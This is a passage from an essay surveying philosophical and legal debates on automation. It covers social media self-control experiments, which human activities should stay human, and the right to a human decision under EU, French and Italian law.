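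Companies that sell attention have little reason to correct this. Calvo and colleagues note that when advertisers are the real customers, a business benefits from methods that increase engagement, even if they manipulate users. They take remarks like "I use it more than I'd like to" as a sign that people's behaviour is not fully autonomous.

People also watch videos for a long time because the videos are good. *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), calls a feature addictive if users would reject it when choosing in advance, and merely engaging if it makes them want more in future too. Both kinds of feature increase the time people spend, so a company that measures only time cannot tell them apart. Predicting clicks more accurately doesn't solve this problem and may make it worse. It might help to predict more accurately what people would choose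 in advance, but only if someone wanted the system to use those predictions.

### The "Digital Addiction" experiment

The brief draws on an earlier experiment from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), designed to measure the gap between what people do and what they would choose beforehand. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Each participant installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

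A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily time limits, which took effect the next day. In most cases participants could not immediately override a limit once they reached it. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept using them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks the group with access to limits used the six apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, a 16% reduction. Participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average to keep the limits for three weeks, probably because they expected to overuse the apps without them.

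A separate random draw decided who would be offered $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. People offered the money cut their use by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps for 19 fewer minutes a day than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 fewer in the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, so using them one day makes people more likely to use them the next.

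Allcott and colleagues combined the two findings in an economic model to produce the study's best-known result. They estimated that without self-control problems people would use these apps for 48 minutes a day less, or 31% less. That is more than twice the reduction the limits achieved, because in the model each lapse also strengthens the habit. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about demand and habit. Some of the other assumptions are conservative. For instance, the model assumes that the limits removed self-control problems completely, and if they removed only some, the true share would be higher.

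Participants also varied widely around the average. Self-control problems accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers, the pandemic had just begun, and the surveys walked people through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Short videos have spread widely since then. Because the experiment didn't vary the feeds, it can't show how much of the problem comes from algorithms and how much from carrying a phone everywhere.

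People can overuse social media apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost each user about $4.62 over three weeks, far less than the value people get from social media. The limits had no statistically significant effect on overall well-being, though participants with limits reported fewer signs of addiction. Even so, in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms and awarded $6 million in damages. The case was the first to reach trial out of thousands about social media addiction.

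### Machines that enforce a person's own plans

The experiment is also good evidence for the opposite case, since software helped the participants. Schelling (1984) included "Automate the behavior" in a list of techniques for self-command in *Self-Command in Practice, in Policy, and in a Theory of Rational Choice*. His example was an implant that would kill him after a stroke severe enough to make survival hideous, before anyone could remove it.

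Few people want a limit that nobody can relax, since it may lock a user into a choice she regrets or lead her to delete the app. But a limit she can dismiss with a tap does little. As a compromise, Allcott and colleagues let some participants extend a limit only after waiting two, five or 20 minutes. If the temptation fades quickly, the user's decision after the wait is closer to what she wanted when she set the limit. How long the wait should be is an open question. The limits built into Apple's and Google's phones mostly let users override them immediately.

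An AI agent could be more discerning, blocking videos on Friday but letting through a call from the woman's sister, and lifting the block if the college cancelled the test. But if she told it on Friday that she had thought it over and the course was a mistake, it would, like Ulysses' crew, have to judge whether she had changed her mind or was just giving in.

One objection is that none of this is self-control, because the software does the controlling. Philosophers disagree about whether self-control requires a particular psychological process or only that people's behaviour matches their commitments. Heath and Anderson's examples favour the second view. On the first, few people who rely on an alarm clock to get up would count as having self-control when they do. Even so, not everything that keeps people to their plans can count. Schelling repeats a story in which the Hungarian philosopher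 Georg Lukács told a young visitor, George Steiner, that he had published so much because he had been under house arrest, which he had not chosen.

House arrest may have done as much for Lukács's writing as any blocker could, but it was control by another. He did not set the rule, he could not change it, and the state did not impose it for his sake. The woman's own time limit is the reverse on each count. Most real cases are mixed:

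- If her college blocks videos on the laptop it lends her, she didn't set the rule, but she can use another device and the college has some interest in her passing.
- If a platform switches on a daily limit by default, as Allcott and colleagues suggest lawmakers could require, she hasn't chosen it but can turn it off.
- If she pays monthly for a blocker, she sets the rule, but the company earns more the longer she needs it.

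The most important of these questions seems to be who can change the rule, because if she can, she has a remedy when the answers to the others are bad. The midnight shutdown shows that a rule can help even if nobody chose it. A rule she chose can also harm her if the company that runs it later changes how it works and she cannot leave.

Elster came to think that the distinction between binding oneself and binding others also matters in politics. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) described constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves. The historian Jens Arup Seip objected that in politics people only ever try to bind others. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to a later book, Elster (2000) calls this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view, and adds that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A law that caps everyone's screen time would be a form of self-control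 for the citizens who want it, but they would also be imposing it on everyone else.

### Two defences of a space free from steering

Some writers worry that even systems that succeeded in getting people to act on their considered judgment would leave them too little freedom. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, a chapter adapted from their book *Re-Engineering Humanity* (2018), Frischmann and Selinger argue that if people consistently behave like "simple machines", which are programmed and fully predictable, something may be wrong with their environment. In a world of what they call engineered determinism, people would still be human beings who deserve respect, but they would "perform rather than live their lives". Frischmann and Selinger defend freedom from engineered determinism and the freedom to be off, meaning not always connected to systems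 that monitor and prompt. They appeal to pluralism, arguing that because people reasonably disagree about what a good life is, those who build the shared world should leave room for different answers, including those of later generations.

In *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, the legal scholar Hildebrandt (2019) argues that people form their identity in response to how others address them, and that they can always resist a description because language is ambiguous. She claims that one can compute the same person in many ways, each giving a different identity, and that people exercise their agency by finding their way among these. She does not claim that people have an inner core that computers cannot reach. From one month of the woman's data, a system could infer that she is a conscientious student or that she is someone who stays up watching videos. If every website then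 acts on the second inference, she has fewer chances to become a conscientious student.

For Hildebrandt, this danger comes from rearranging someone's surroundings on the belief that the inference is correct, whether or not it is. Her argument for limiting automation would therefore hold however accurate the systems became. She would keep machine learning but make it "agonistic", meaning that the people a system affects take part in its design and can contest its results.

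One objection to both defences is that no environment is neutral. Supermarkets, churches and office doors all steer people, and Heath and Anderson's account implies that someone without such surroundings would have less self-control. Removing obstacles steers people too. *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review in The New Atlantis of Nicholas Carr's book on automation, observes that "frictionless" design works by introducing new systems, which then shape what people do.

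Frischmann and Selinger accept that built environments have always shaped people. Frischmann told The Economist that civilisations have re-engineered humanity for millennia, but that the combination of digital networks with sophisticated social engineering is new. The two reply that built environments can leave people more or less freedom, and they ask builders to leave more. Hildebrandt could say something similar, since on her view other people always shape the self, and the harm comes when it is shaped so consistently that the person can no longer contest it.

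This is a good answer to the claim that all steering is alike, but it makes the line between kinds of steering hard to draw. Whether people can switch a system off is a better test than whether it makes them predictable. A woman who uses a blocker to study every Friday is as predictable as one who watches videos every Friday, but she arranged it on purpose. Even so, an off switch may not be enough. Allcott and colleagues describe research by Bursztyn and others, which found that some users would prefer a platform not to exist but stay on it because leaving alone would mean missing out. Some American parents have responded with a collective precommitment, though the children are the ones who go without phones. The parents pledge not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, and the pledge takes effect only when ten families from the same school year have signed.

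## The view that some activities should stay human

If the former warehouse worker lets an assistant write to her sister every Sunday, the sister may be right to feel hurt, even if the worker stays in charge of the arrangement and never regrets it. The fault would then concern the purpose of writing to a sister, not autonomy or self-control.

Some writers think many activities should stay human. An activity may lose its point when a machine does it, as Selinger thinks affectionate messages do. People may also lose something of themselves, for example if they never learn to comfort others because they never have to. Both arguments are about how people live as well as who decides, and both can apply even when the machine does the job well.

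### Labour, work and action

In *The Human Condition*, Arendt (1958) divides the active life into labour, work and action. Labour keeps the body alive, and it never ends because people use up its products almost at once. Work makes things that last, such as tables, buildings and paintings, which together form a world that outlives its makers. Action is what people do directly with one another, mostly by speaking. It depends on what Arendt calls plurality, the fact that all people are human but no two are ever the same.

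A family dinner can involve labour, work and action. Cooking the meal is labour, making the table was work, and a guest's announcement that she is leaving the family business is action. For Arendt, to act is to begin something that nobody could have expected from what went before. The guest can't control how the others respond, which is why action almost never achieves its purpose.

Action also reveals who someone is. The guest may be generous, short-tempered and good with numbers, but these traits describe what she is, and many other people share them. Who she is shows in what she says and does, and others usually see it better than she can. Arendt compares it to the daimon of Greek religion, a spirit that looks over a person's shoulder all her life and is visible only to the people she meets.

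It follows that a machine can replace people much more easily in some activities than in others. Bread feeds people whoever baked it. Arendt says that a work of art keeps its relevance even if nobody knows the artist's name, but that an action with no "who" attached to it is meaningless. She notes that people can live without labouring or making anything useful, as slaveholders did, and that such lives may be unjust but are certainly human. But a life without speech and action "has ceased to be a human life". On this account, machines could do all the labour and much of the work without taking anything essential away from people, but they could not act in people's place.

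Arendt was thinking mainly of politics, and she says action appears fully only in public, so applying her account to a message between sisters stretches it. But the stretch is probably fair, because she also says that a "web" of relationships, made of words and deeds, exists wherever people live together.

### Labourers without labour

In her prologue, Arendt predicted that automation would probably empty the factories within a few decades and free people from labour, their oldest burden. A privileged few had always had this freedom, but she thought modern society had come to admire labour so much that it no longer knew of any higher activities that would make the freedom worth having. Even presidents and prime ministers, she thought, saw their offices as jobs. She warned that the result would be "a society of laborers without labor" and that "nothing could be worse".

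Arendt feared what people would do with their time if they gave up labour. She did not consider labour too valuable to give up, since she ranked it below work and action. Marx had hoped that people would use their free time for higher pursuits. Arendt replied that a labourer's spare time "is never spent in anything but consumption", and that appetites grow with the time available to satisfy them. She contrasted modern leisure with the Greek *skhole*, which meant abstaining from consumption as well as from labour.

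"Never" is too strong. Retired people run allotments, sit on school boards and look after grandchildren. Arendt reports in her footnotes that medieval workers had 141 official holidays, and these included processions and plays as well as eating and drinking. The warning is more convincing as a claim about what a society is likely to do if it values people only for their jobs. It also doesn't depend on machines making mistakes, because better machines would bring the problem sooner.

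### Weizenbaum's judge and psychiatrist

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum called the prospect of a computer as judge, therapist or teacher "a monstrous obscenity". In the 1960s, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he had written ELIZA, an early chatbot. One of its scripts, DOCTOR, imitated a psychiatrist by replying with follow-up questions. Weizenbaum had hoped the program would reduce people's enthusiasm for machines, but Invention & Technology's *Joe and Eliza* recounts that some users sat at the terminal for hours. Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025) reports that colleagues who should have known better asked for privacy so that they could tell it their secrets.

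In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these may be correct, but argued that computers "ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in Berry, *Judging Computation*, 2024). According to Just Tech's summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he separated deciding from choosing. Deciding is a computation that someone could eventually program, whereas choosing comes from judgment, which can take account of emotions and other non-mathematical factors.

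Weizenbaum makes two arguments in this passage. The first is that nobody yet knows how to make a computer wise, so "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" limits this argument to the present. The second is that a computer always and necessarily reaches even its correct decisions "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". If he is right, improving the decisions would not answer this objection.

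It is not obvious why the basis should matter if the decision is right. Suppose that after months in bed the woman tells a psychiatrist she no longer sees the point of getting better. A system that has compared her words with a million transcripts might choose the treatment most likely to help her. A psychiatrist who has been ill or afraid might choose the same treatment and also know what she means. For setting the dose of a drug, this extra knowledge seems to add nothing. For the conversation it may add a good deal, because being understood by someone may be part of what she came for. (A judge raises another issue as well, whether the person in the dock is owed a human judge, which concerns respect more than the activity of judging.)

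ELIZA's users complicate Weizenbaum's case, since they evidently got something out of talking to a machine. He could answer that they were under an illusion, and a professor at the institute recalled that many of them didn't understand they were talking to a computer. But this can hardly explain why colleagues who knew how such programs worked also got something out of it. Some people may find it easier to confide in something that can't gossip or be shocked.

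Weizenbaum also described a computer's decision as a logical process with only one possible outcome. That description doesn't fit current chatbots, which often give different answers to the same question. His argument is less affected, because he had already observed that computers can flip coins, and a coin flip isn't judgment. Berry suggests treating the limits of computation as ethical, so that some issues would count as "uncomputable" because a society deems them inappropriate for computers, but this doesn't determine which issues those should be.

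Berry's *The Limits of Computation* gives a clearer account of another of Weizenbaum's worries, that computers had strengthened an older pressure on people to see themselves as mechanisms. A psychiatrist who comes to regard her own judgment as slow, unreliable calculation has lost something even if she keeps her job.

### What the encyclical asks people to keep

*Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching), is about the human person in the age of AI (Leo XIV, 2026). He rejects the idea that technology is an enemy of humanity and wants it to relieve people of dangerous and repetitive tasks. But he argues that when efficiency becomes the final measure of value, people start to see themselves as projects to be optimised. He measures a civilisation by the care it can offer. In his view, people learn to care by doing it, through small acts such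 as reading stories to a child, keeping an old person company or making a home welcoming. He writes that these gestures "train us to recognize others as persons worthy of attention".

Responsibility is the encyclical's other main theme. If an algorithm in practice decides who deserves a loan or a public service, and nobody answers for the decision, then compassion and forgiveness disappear as political acts. Leo notes that a machine can simulate empathy, so he also wants someone who must account for the decision, justify it and repair any harm. He adds that automated systems lack the hope that people can change, which would matter to anyone with past problems on their record.

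Some of his claims rest on theology, but several of these have a second support that does not:

| Claim | Support from theology | Support without theology |
|---|---|---|
| Work belongs to a good life | Human work continues the work of the Creator | People develop, form ties and contribute to their community through work |
| People should not try to escape every human limit | Weakness opens people to God, whose grace alone takes them beyond their nature | Anyone who loves will suffer, and compassion grows out of shared weakness |
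| Nobody can calculate a person's future | Grace elevates human freedom | People change through their mistakes and relationships |

The secular versions are generally weaker. The claim that compassion grows out of weakness does not justify leaving any particular illness uncured, and Leo himself says it is right to relieve suffering. It also does not show that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". Most people would agree without any theology that humanity must never be replaced, since that would be bad for the people concerned. That it must never be surpassed is harder to defend to someone who does not believe that human nature is a gift with a purpose, and who sees a longer memory as no different in kind from a pair of glasses. The arguments about care and accountability do not depend on theology.

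Another premise is more philosophical than religious. Leo says AI systems have no experiences, feel no joy or pain, and do not know "from within" what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He states this flatly, although one paragraph earlier he says that how these systems work internally remains largely unknown and that any statement about AI may soon be outdated. Doubt about whether machines lack an inner life would weaken any argument that relies on that premise.

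The argument about responsibility relies on it less. Leo returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI. In his address, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that because people develop AI, they are responsible for guiding it, changing it and sometimes refusing it. He called machines tools and opposed giving them rights or legal personhood. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* gives his reason in English: people who suffer harm would be left "to confront a faceless entity". Legal personhood can help victims, since it gives people harmed by a company someone to sue. But a company has directors and owners, whereas a system with legal personhood of its own might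 let its makers avoid responsibility.

He also said that "certain decisions must never be delegated", then asked that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, including those made with weapons, remain under effective human oversight. The second demand is weaker, because an official who supervises a system has delegated something to it, even if she can overrule it.

### The tools that made people

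One might object that there has never been a purely human way of life to protect from machines. The philosopher Andy Clark argues in *Natural-Born Cyborgs* (2003) that human minds are built to merge with tools, so that a notebook or a phone can become part of how someone thinks. Bernard Stiegler goes further in *Technics and Time* (1994), arguing that humans and their tools came into being together, with no finished human nature beforehand. Peter-Paul Verbeek argues in *Moralizing Technology* (2011) that tools also change moral life. His example is ultrasound, which presents a fetus as a possible patient and makes expectant parents responsible for decisions about it. If a scanner can help to make someone a parent in this sense, it seems arbitrary to say that parenthood must stay free of machines.

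The objection is right about history, and the writers it is aimed at mostly agree with it. Leo says technology has been part of human history from the beginning. Arendt calls people "conditioned beings" because everything they make or touch becomes a condition of their lives. She denies that labour, work and action add up to a human nature, and says that people who emigrated to another planet, where these activities as we know them would make no sense, would still be human.

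Whether all tools are alike is still in dispute. The objection that people have always lived with tools doesn't show that every tool is good for them, any more than the fact that people have always eaten shows that every diet is good for them. Stiegler himself thought that technology could be a poison as well as a remedy, and that automation could strip people of their knowledge of how to make things and how to live.

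A more useful distinction is between tools that help people do something and machines that do it instead of them. A pen or a spellchecker helps the woman write to her sister, while the assistant writes the message as she does something else. Greetings cards fall in between, since a stranger wrote the verse but she chose one her sister would laugh at. The line is blurred, and it probably depends on how much attention she gave the message rather than how advanced the technology was. For example, a paralysed man who composes each sentence through a brain implant has written his own letter, but a king who told a scribe to send something affectionate had not.

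### A list that keeps getting shorter

People have often named something that only humans could do, such as playing chess well, translating a novel or proving a deep theorem, and then watched a machine do it. If we reserve for humans only what machines can't do, the list will therefore shrink, perhaps to nothing. Defenders of the list may also seem to redraw it whenever a machine masters something on it. Arendt already wrote in 1958 that computers had proved the modern age wrong to regard "reckoning with consequences" as the highest human capacity. A sceptic might ask whether she would have thought so if computers had been worse at it.

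Arendt had other grounds, separating logical reasoning and the search for knowledge from what she called thought, which has no aim outside itself and produces no results. A search for knowledge ends when it succeeds, but a person can think about her mother's death for forty years without getting closer to finishing. If Arendt's point were that machines cannot think in this sense, however, it would be one more item on the list of things machines supposedly cannot do.

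A better reply drops the list and bases the boundary on the value of doing something oneself, which does not depend on being the best at it or the only one able to do it. Chess computers have beaten world champions since 1997, but people still play because they want to find the move themselves. Weightlifting is not pointless just because a forklift can lift more. The woman may want to cook her sister's birthday dinner even though a restaurant would do it better, and her reason would be just as good if robots ran the restaurant's kitchen.

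This reply holds no matter how much machines improve, but it supports less than many defenders want. It gives people a reason to do things themselves, but usually no reason to stop machines from doing them too. Chess players, for example, need a rule against computers only during tournaments. The reply also doesn't protect jobs, since a translator may love translating, but her publisher is paying for the translated book.

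The case for keeping machines out of an activity is stronger when a machine can do it only in a person's place. People can keep playing chess while machines play it too, but if a machine writes someone's message to their sister, that person no longer writes it, and the sister may lose something as well.

### A good life without necessary work

The third objection comes from Danaher, who welcomes what Arendt feared. He argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that paid work is bad for most people and getting worse, so they should be glad if machines take it over. He worries more about automation outside work, because if machines also make the discoveries and solve the moral problems, people's efforts may no longer contribute much to what is good in the world. His preferred answer is a "virtual utopia", in which people devote themselves to games and other low-stakes pursuits and find skill,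 friendship and achievement in them.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology has solved every practical problem. Beyond losing their jobs, people would no longer need to exercise, because a drug would keep them fit, or to study, because a machine could put the knowledge in their heads. Bostrom thinks that a great deal of value could remain, including pleasure, rich experience and activities people enjoy for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial goals, and traditions and relationships could still require people's own effort. For example, if a friend wants a song that someone made without help, a machine cannot supply it.

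Arendt would presumably ask whether a society that has judged people by their jobs for centuries would know how to live like this. Leo XIV thinks widespread loss of work would leave many people in forced inactivity, without responsibility or daily tasks, and he calls work "a requirement of the human condition". That claim is hard to reconcile with the case of the former warehouse worker. Her life was no less human in the years when her back kept her from working, and Leo would surely agree, since he warns against judging people by what they produce. Work must then be a normal way to get certain goods, such as company, skill and a reason to get up, and it is at least possible to get these elsewhere.

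Games rarely let people do work that others need. When the woman does the accounts for a small bakery, the bakery needs them done. If she made up a set of accounts as a puzzle, she might enjoy them more, but nobody would be worse off if she stopped. Some people would hardly notice the difference, while others might find it hard to take a life of self-chosen puzzles seriously. Bostrom's song suggests a partial answer, since people can need one another for reasons unrelated to necessary work. It is hard to judge in advance how far this would make up for the loss, because the nearest examples, aristocrats and pensioners, have lived among people who were still working for them.

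The objection applies to the defence of work but leaves the defence of human activities mostly intact, because the lives that Danaher and Bostrom recommend consist largely of people doing for themselves what a machine could do for them.

### Friendship, a child and a theorem

An AI companion might remember more than any friend and never be too tired to talk. Leo XIV grants that such company can sometimes be genuinely helpful, but says that simulated words build only the appearance of a relationship. His deeper worry is that people may gradually lose the desire for real relationships. This is a factual prediction, and his encyclical offers no evidence for it. If the problem is that the companion does not care about its user, then a machine that did care could be a friend, and this reason for keeping friendship human would no longer apply.

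The sister wants to hear from the woman herself, so a message from a machine with real feelings would still disappoint her as much as one from a hired letter-writer. She objects to any substitute, human or not. The same may be true of friendship in general, since friends are attached to particular people and not to whoever performs the function best. This also suggests that an artificial companion does little harm when it takes nobody's place. An old man with no living relatives might talk to one in the evenings without replacing anyone, unless his neighbours stop calling because he has it.

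Raising a child involves dozens of tasks, and few parents would mind if a machine sterilised the bottles. Reading aloud is a harder case. A machine can do all the voices and never skips a page, so if the purpose were vocabulary, it might well be the better reader. But the child may also want her father to read to her, and if Leo is right about how people learn to care, the father is learning something too. He needn't do it every night. Parents have always shared the job with grandparents, nurses and schools, so it's hard to name any single task that they must keep. A father who gave up these tasks one by one would not stop raising his child on any particular evening, but once he had given up all of them, he would no longer be raising her.

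The value of doing it himself is also more limited here than in chess, because the child has more at stake than he does. If a monitor detects a dangerous fever better than he can, his wish to watch over her himself counts for very little. He has a stronger claim to reading the bedtime story himself, partly because she loses little if he reads it badly.

Mathematics seems at first like the opposite case, since a theorem is equally true whoever proves it. Arendt would have agreed, because she thought scientific results join the world of made things as any other product does. In November 2026 an AI research system proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had posed with Andris Ambainis. Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it.

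That last step matters if mathematicians want more than a list of true statements. William Thurston argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that their real aim is to advance human understanding. A machine's proof may help them understand, but it can't understand for them, just as nobody can learn to swim for someone else. On this view, people would still have mathematics to do even if they used every proof that machines produce.

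Mathematicians do lose the chance to be first when a machine solves their problem. Chess players can ignore the computer and start a new game, but a mathematician who has spent twenty years on one problem cannot make it unsolved again. This is a real loss, but a weak reason to hold the machines back. Everyone else who wanted the answer would have to wait, and she would have lost just as much if a rival had solved it first. Younger mathematicians may face a different problem. A supervisor can still give a student a question that a machine could settle in an afternoon, and ask her not to use one. The student may learn as much from the work as her supervisor did at that stage, but she will know that nobody is waiting for the answer.

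## The view that people are owed a decision by another person

Some philosophers and lawyers think that anyone facing a serious decision by somebody else is owed a person who makes it, or at least reviews it, however good the machine's record. Their concern is with people such as a claimant waiting for a letter from the benefits office, or the defendant whom Weizenbaum did not want a computer to judge. These people must live with what somebody else decides, whereas a student who proves a theorem herself, or a father who reads the bedtime story himself, is choosing how to live.

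Lawyers call this the right to a human decision, which is a claim to have one's case decided, or decided again, by a person with the power to settle it. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, finds some version of this right in proposals from the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. The proposals differ a good deal in what they would let the claimant do.

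### Contesting, opting out and excluding

A person might have a right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, or to opt out beforehand and have a person decide from the start. Or the law might exclude machines from a kind of decision, whatever the people concerned prefer. The philosopher Tasioulas (2023), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and the ICML paper both distinguish these three forms.

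Suppose the benefits office automates disability claims completely. If the former warehouse worker has a right to contest, she can ask an official to reconsider a refusal. This costs the office fairly little, since people whose claims are approved rarely object. But she has to suspect that something is wrong and find the energy to object in a week when she may be in bed. The official also needs the power to reverse the refusal, because merely confirming that the software ran properly wouldn't help her.

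With a right to opt out, an applicant can tick a box on the form to have an official decide her case, without first being refused by the system. However, she must choose before she knows how the system or the official would treat her. If the system takes four minutes and the officials take four months, she may not be able to wait for an official. An office that wanted few people to tick the box could understaff the human queue.

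Exclusion solves that problem because every claim goes to an official, but it also overrides claimants who would prefer the machine. Its supporters therefore need a reason that holds even when the claimant objects, whereas the other two forms leave the choice to her.

Tasioulas doesn't think the right covers every decision. Traffic lights and automated queues are probably too trivial, while killing, imprisonment, hiring, firing and university admission are plausible candidates. He argues that the case is stronger when a decision seriously affects someone and requires balancing values on which reasonable people disagree. The disability claim fits, at least where it depends on whether one could "reasonably expect" the woman to work. He also suggests that people may have a right to live in a society that reserves enough of its important decisions for humans, though each society could choose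 for itself many of the decisions to reserve. On that view, automating disability claims might be acceptable in a country that left sentencing, asylum and school marks to people, and unacceptable in one that had already automated all three.

### From the French data law to SCHUFA

France legislated first. Its 1978 law on data processing barred courts from basing any decision "involving an appraisal of human conduct" on automated processing that described someone's profile or personality, in the translation given by the legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*. A second clause barred administrators and private bodies only from using such processing as the sole basis for a decision, so a French official could give a personality profile some weight, but a judge could not. Later summaries tend to lose this difference. Shany (2023), in *From digital rights to international human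 rights*, describes the law as a ban on sole reliance, and Huq says the second clause extended the same rule to administrators.

The milder standard is the one that spread. A 1995 EU directive adopted a version of it, and since 2018 it has been in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. There are three exceptions:

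- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Even when an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Article 22 also restricts all three exceptions when the decision uses sensitive data, including health data.

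An EU benefits office therefore couldn't automate the decision on the woman's claim on its own authority. It would most likely need a statute, which would have to serve a substantial public interest because her doctor's letters are health data. The office could also ask for her explicit consent, but consent means little from someone who needs the money. If parliament passed such a statute, Article 22 would require suitable safeguards but wouldn't expressly require that they involve an official.

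Much of the legal argument has been about the word "solely". In their guidance, Europe's data-protection authorities treat a decision as outside Article 22 if a person meaningfully reviews it, but Huq points out that the regulation doesn't specify how to assess the quality of that review. An office might hope to avoid the article by having someone glance at each file.

The EU's Court of Justice made Article 22 harder to avoid in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied information about her. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Otherwise borrowers would have had little protection, because the agency could deny deciding anything and the lender could not explain the score.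 Huq reports that a German court had placed credit scoring outside the rule under the 1995 directive. Although Article 22 looks like a right to opt out, the Court of Justice read it as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects. The article does have large exceptions.

By the same reasoning, if officials at the benefits office nearly always follow the system's score, the score may count as the decision even though an official signs every letter. But the court did not set a threshold for "strongly". An official who follows the score in nine cases out of ten may be careless, or may be following a score that is usually right.

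Article 22 may soon change. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package of amendments to EU digital law, including the GDPR, that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The Commission's draft rewrites the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, and would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission were still to come. The package was still a proposal, and had not changed Article 22.

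### The reserve of humanity

Italy has gone further than the GDPR. Ragone (2026), in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica*, explains that Article 14 of Italy's Law 132/2025 lets public bodies use AI to support human decisions but not to replace them. Article 15 keeps every assessment of facts, evidence and law for the judge and rules out "predictive justice", so a defendant can't choose to be judged by a machine.

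These rules followed a dispute over an algorithm that the education ministry had used to assign thousands of teachers to posts under a 2015 hiring plan. The teachers did not know how it worked, could not check the result, and had no responsible person to talk to. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, held that an algorithm is an administrative rule made by people, not by the machine, so people remain responsible for it. Legal writers have since developed the idea of a "reserve of humanity", meaning that some public decisions must not be delegated to machines at all.

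Its main advocate in Spain is the administrative lawyer Ponce Solé, who sets it out in *El derecho a una buena administración, la automatización, los sistemas algorítmicos* (2025). The idea draws on public employment law, which reserves certain powers for civil servants. Ponce Solé would let a machine decide alone if the law fixes the outcome once the facts are known, but would require a person to decide if the law leaves room for judgment. German law similarly permits a fully automated administrative act only where a statute allows it and there is neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. In Galicia, the regional government automated the award and refusal of certain employment grants, but only for files in which a computer could check every requirement. In the woman's case, software could decide whether her form arrived before the deadline, but an official would have to decide whether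 she could reasonably be expected to work.

The reserve of humanity differs from human oversight, which Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Oversight can leave the decision to the machine while a person watches. An official who monitors a thousand automated refusals a day and can stop the system is overseeing it, but she hasn't decided any of the claims. Ragone describes the reserve as a limit on what the state may delegate, and would shift attention from control over the process to who makes the final decision.

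One weakness is that a legislature can turn a discretionary decision into a rule-bound one. It could replace "reasonably expect" with a points table, in which being unable to walk fifty metres scores ten and being unable to sit for an hour scores six. Ponce Solé argues that an office acts illegally if it programs rigid rules where the law has left it discretion, but this objection doesn't apply to a legislature that changes the law itself. The claimant would lose her human decision without anyone breaking the rule, so one would need a moral argument to show that this wrongs her.

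### Dignity

The usual argument begins with Kant, who held that people must never treat one another merely as means. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court relied on human dignity when it overturned a law that would have let the state shoot down a hijacked plane. It said the passengers would have been "treated as objects and at the same time deprived of their rights", in Huq's translation.

A machine wouldn't do anything so terrible to the woman, but she might still feel handled. She has her own understanding of her life, including what a good week is like and how she suffers for it afterwards. Someone who decides about her respectfully has to respond to this understanding. A system that matches her answers to past cases sorts her like a parcel, even when it reaches the right decision. Shany reports a similar worry among lawmakers, that automated decisions replace people with their "data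 shadows".

Yet the German case shows that having a human decide is not enough, because a minister would have given the order to shoot. It's also hard to see how a system uses a claimant merely as a means when it pays her correctly and on time, under rules that people wrote for her benefit. Huq distrusts the word "dignity" for another reason. He cites a survey that found five different meanings of it in US Supreme Court opinions, and thinks it is useful only once a fuller theory gives it content. The objection is fair, but it doesn't rule out such a theory. Defenders of the argument still have to explain what another person's decision gives the claimant that a correct machine can't.

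### Answerability

Tasioulas proposes that another person can answer for the decision. He first considers people's wish to understand why a decision went against them, which requires the right kind of explanation. He mentions an image classifier that could tell wolves from huskies, but only by detecting snow in the picture. Another system, Lex Machina, predicts the results of US patent cases better than patent lawyers do, using facts such as the names of the judges and law firms. If the benefits system refused the woman because claimants from her clinic usually lose, the refusal might be correct, but she would still have no reason that justified it.

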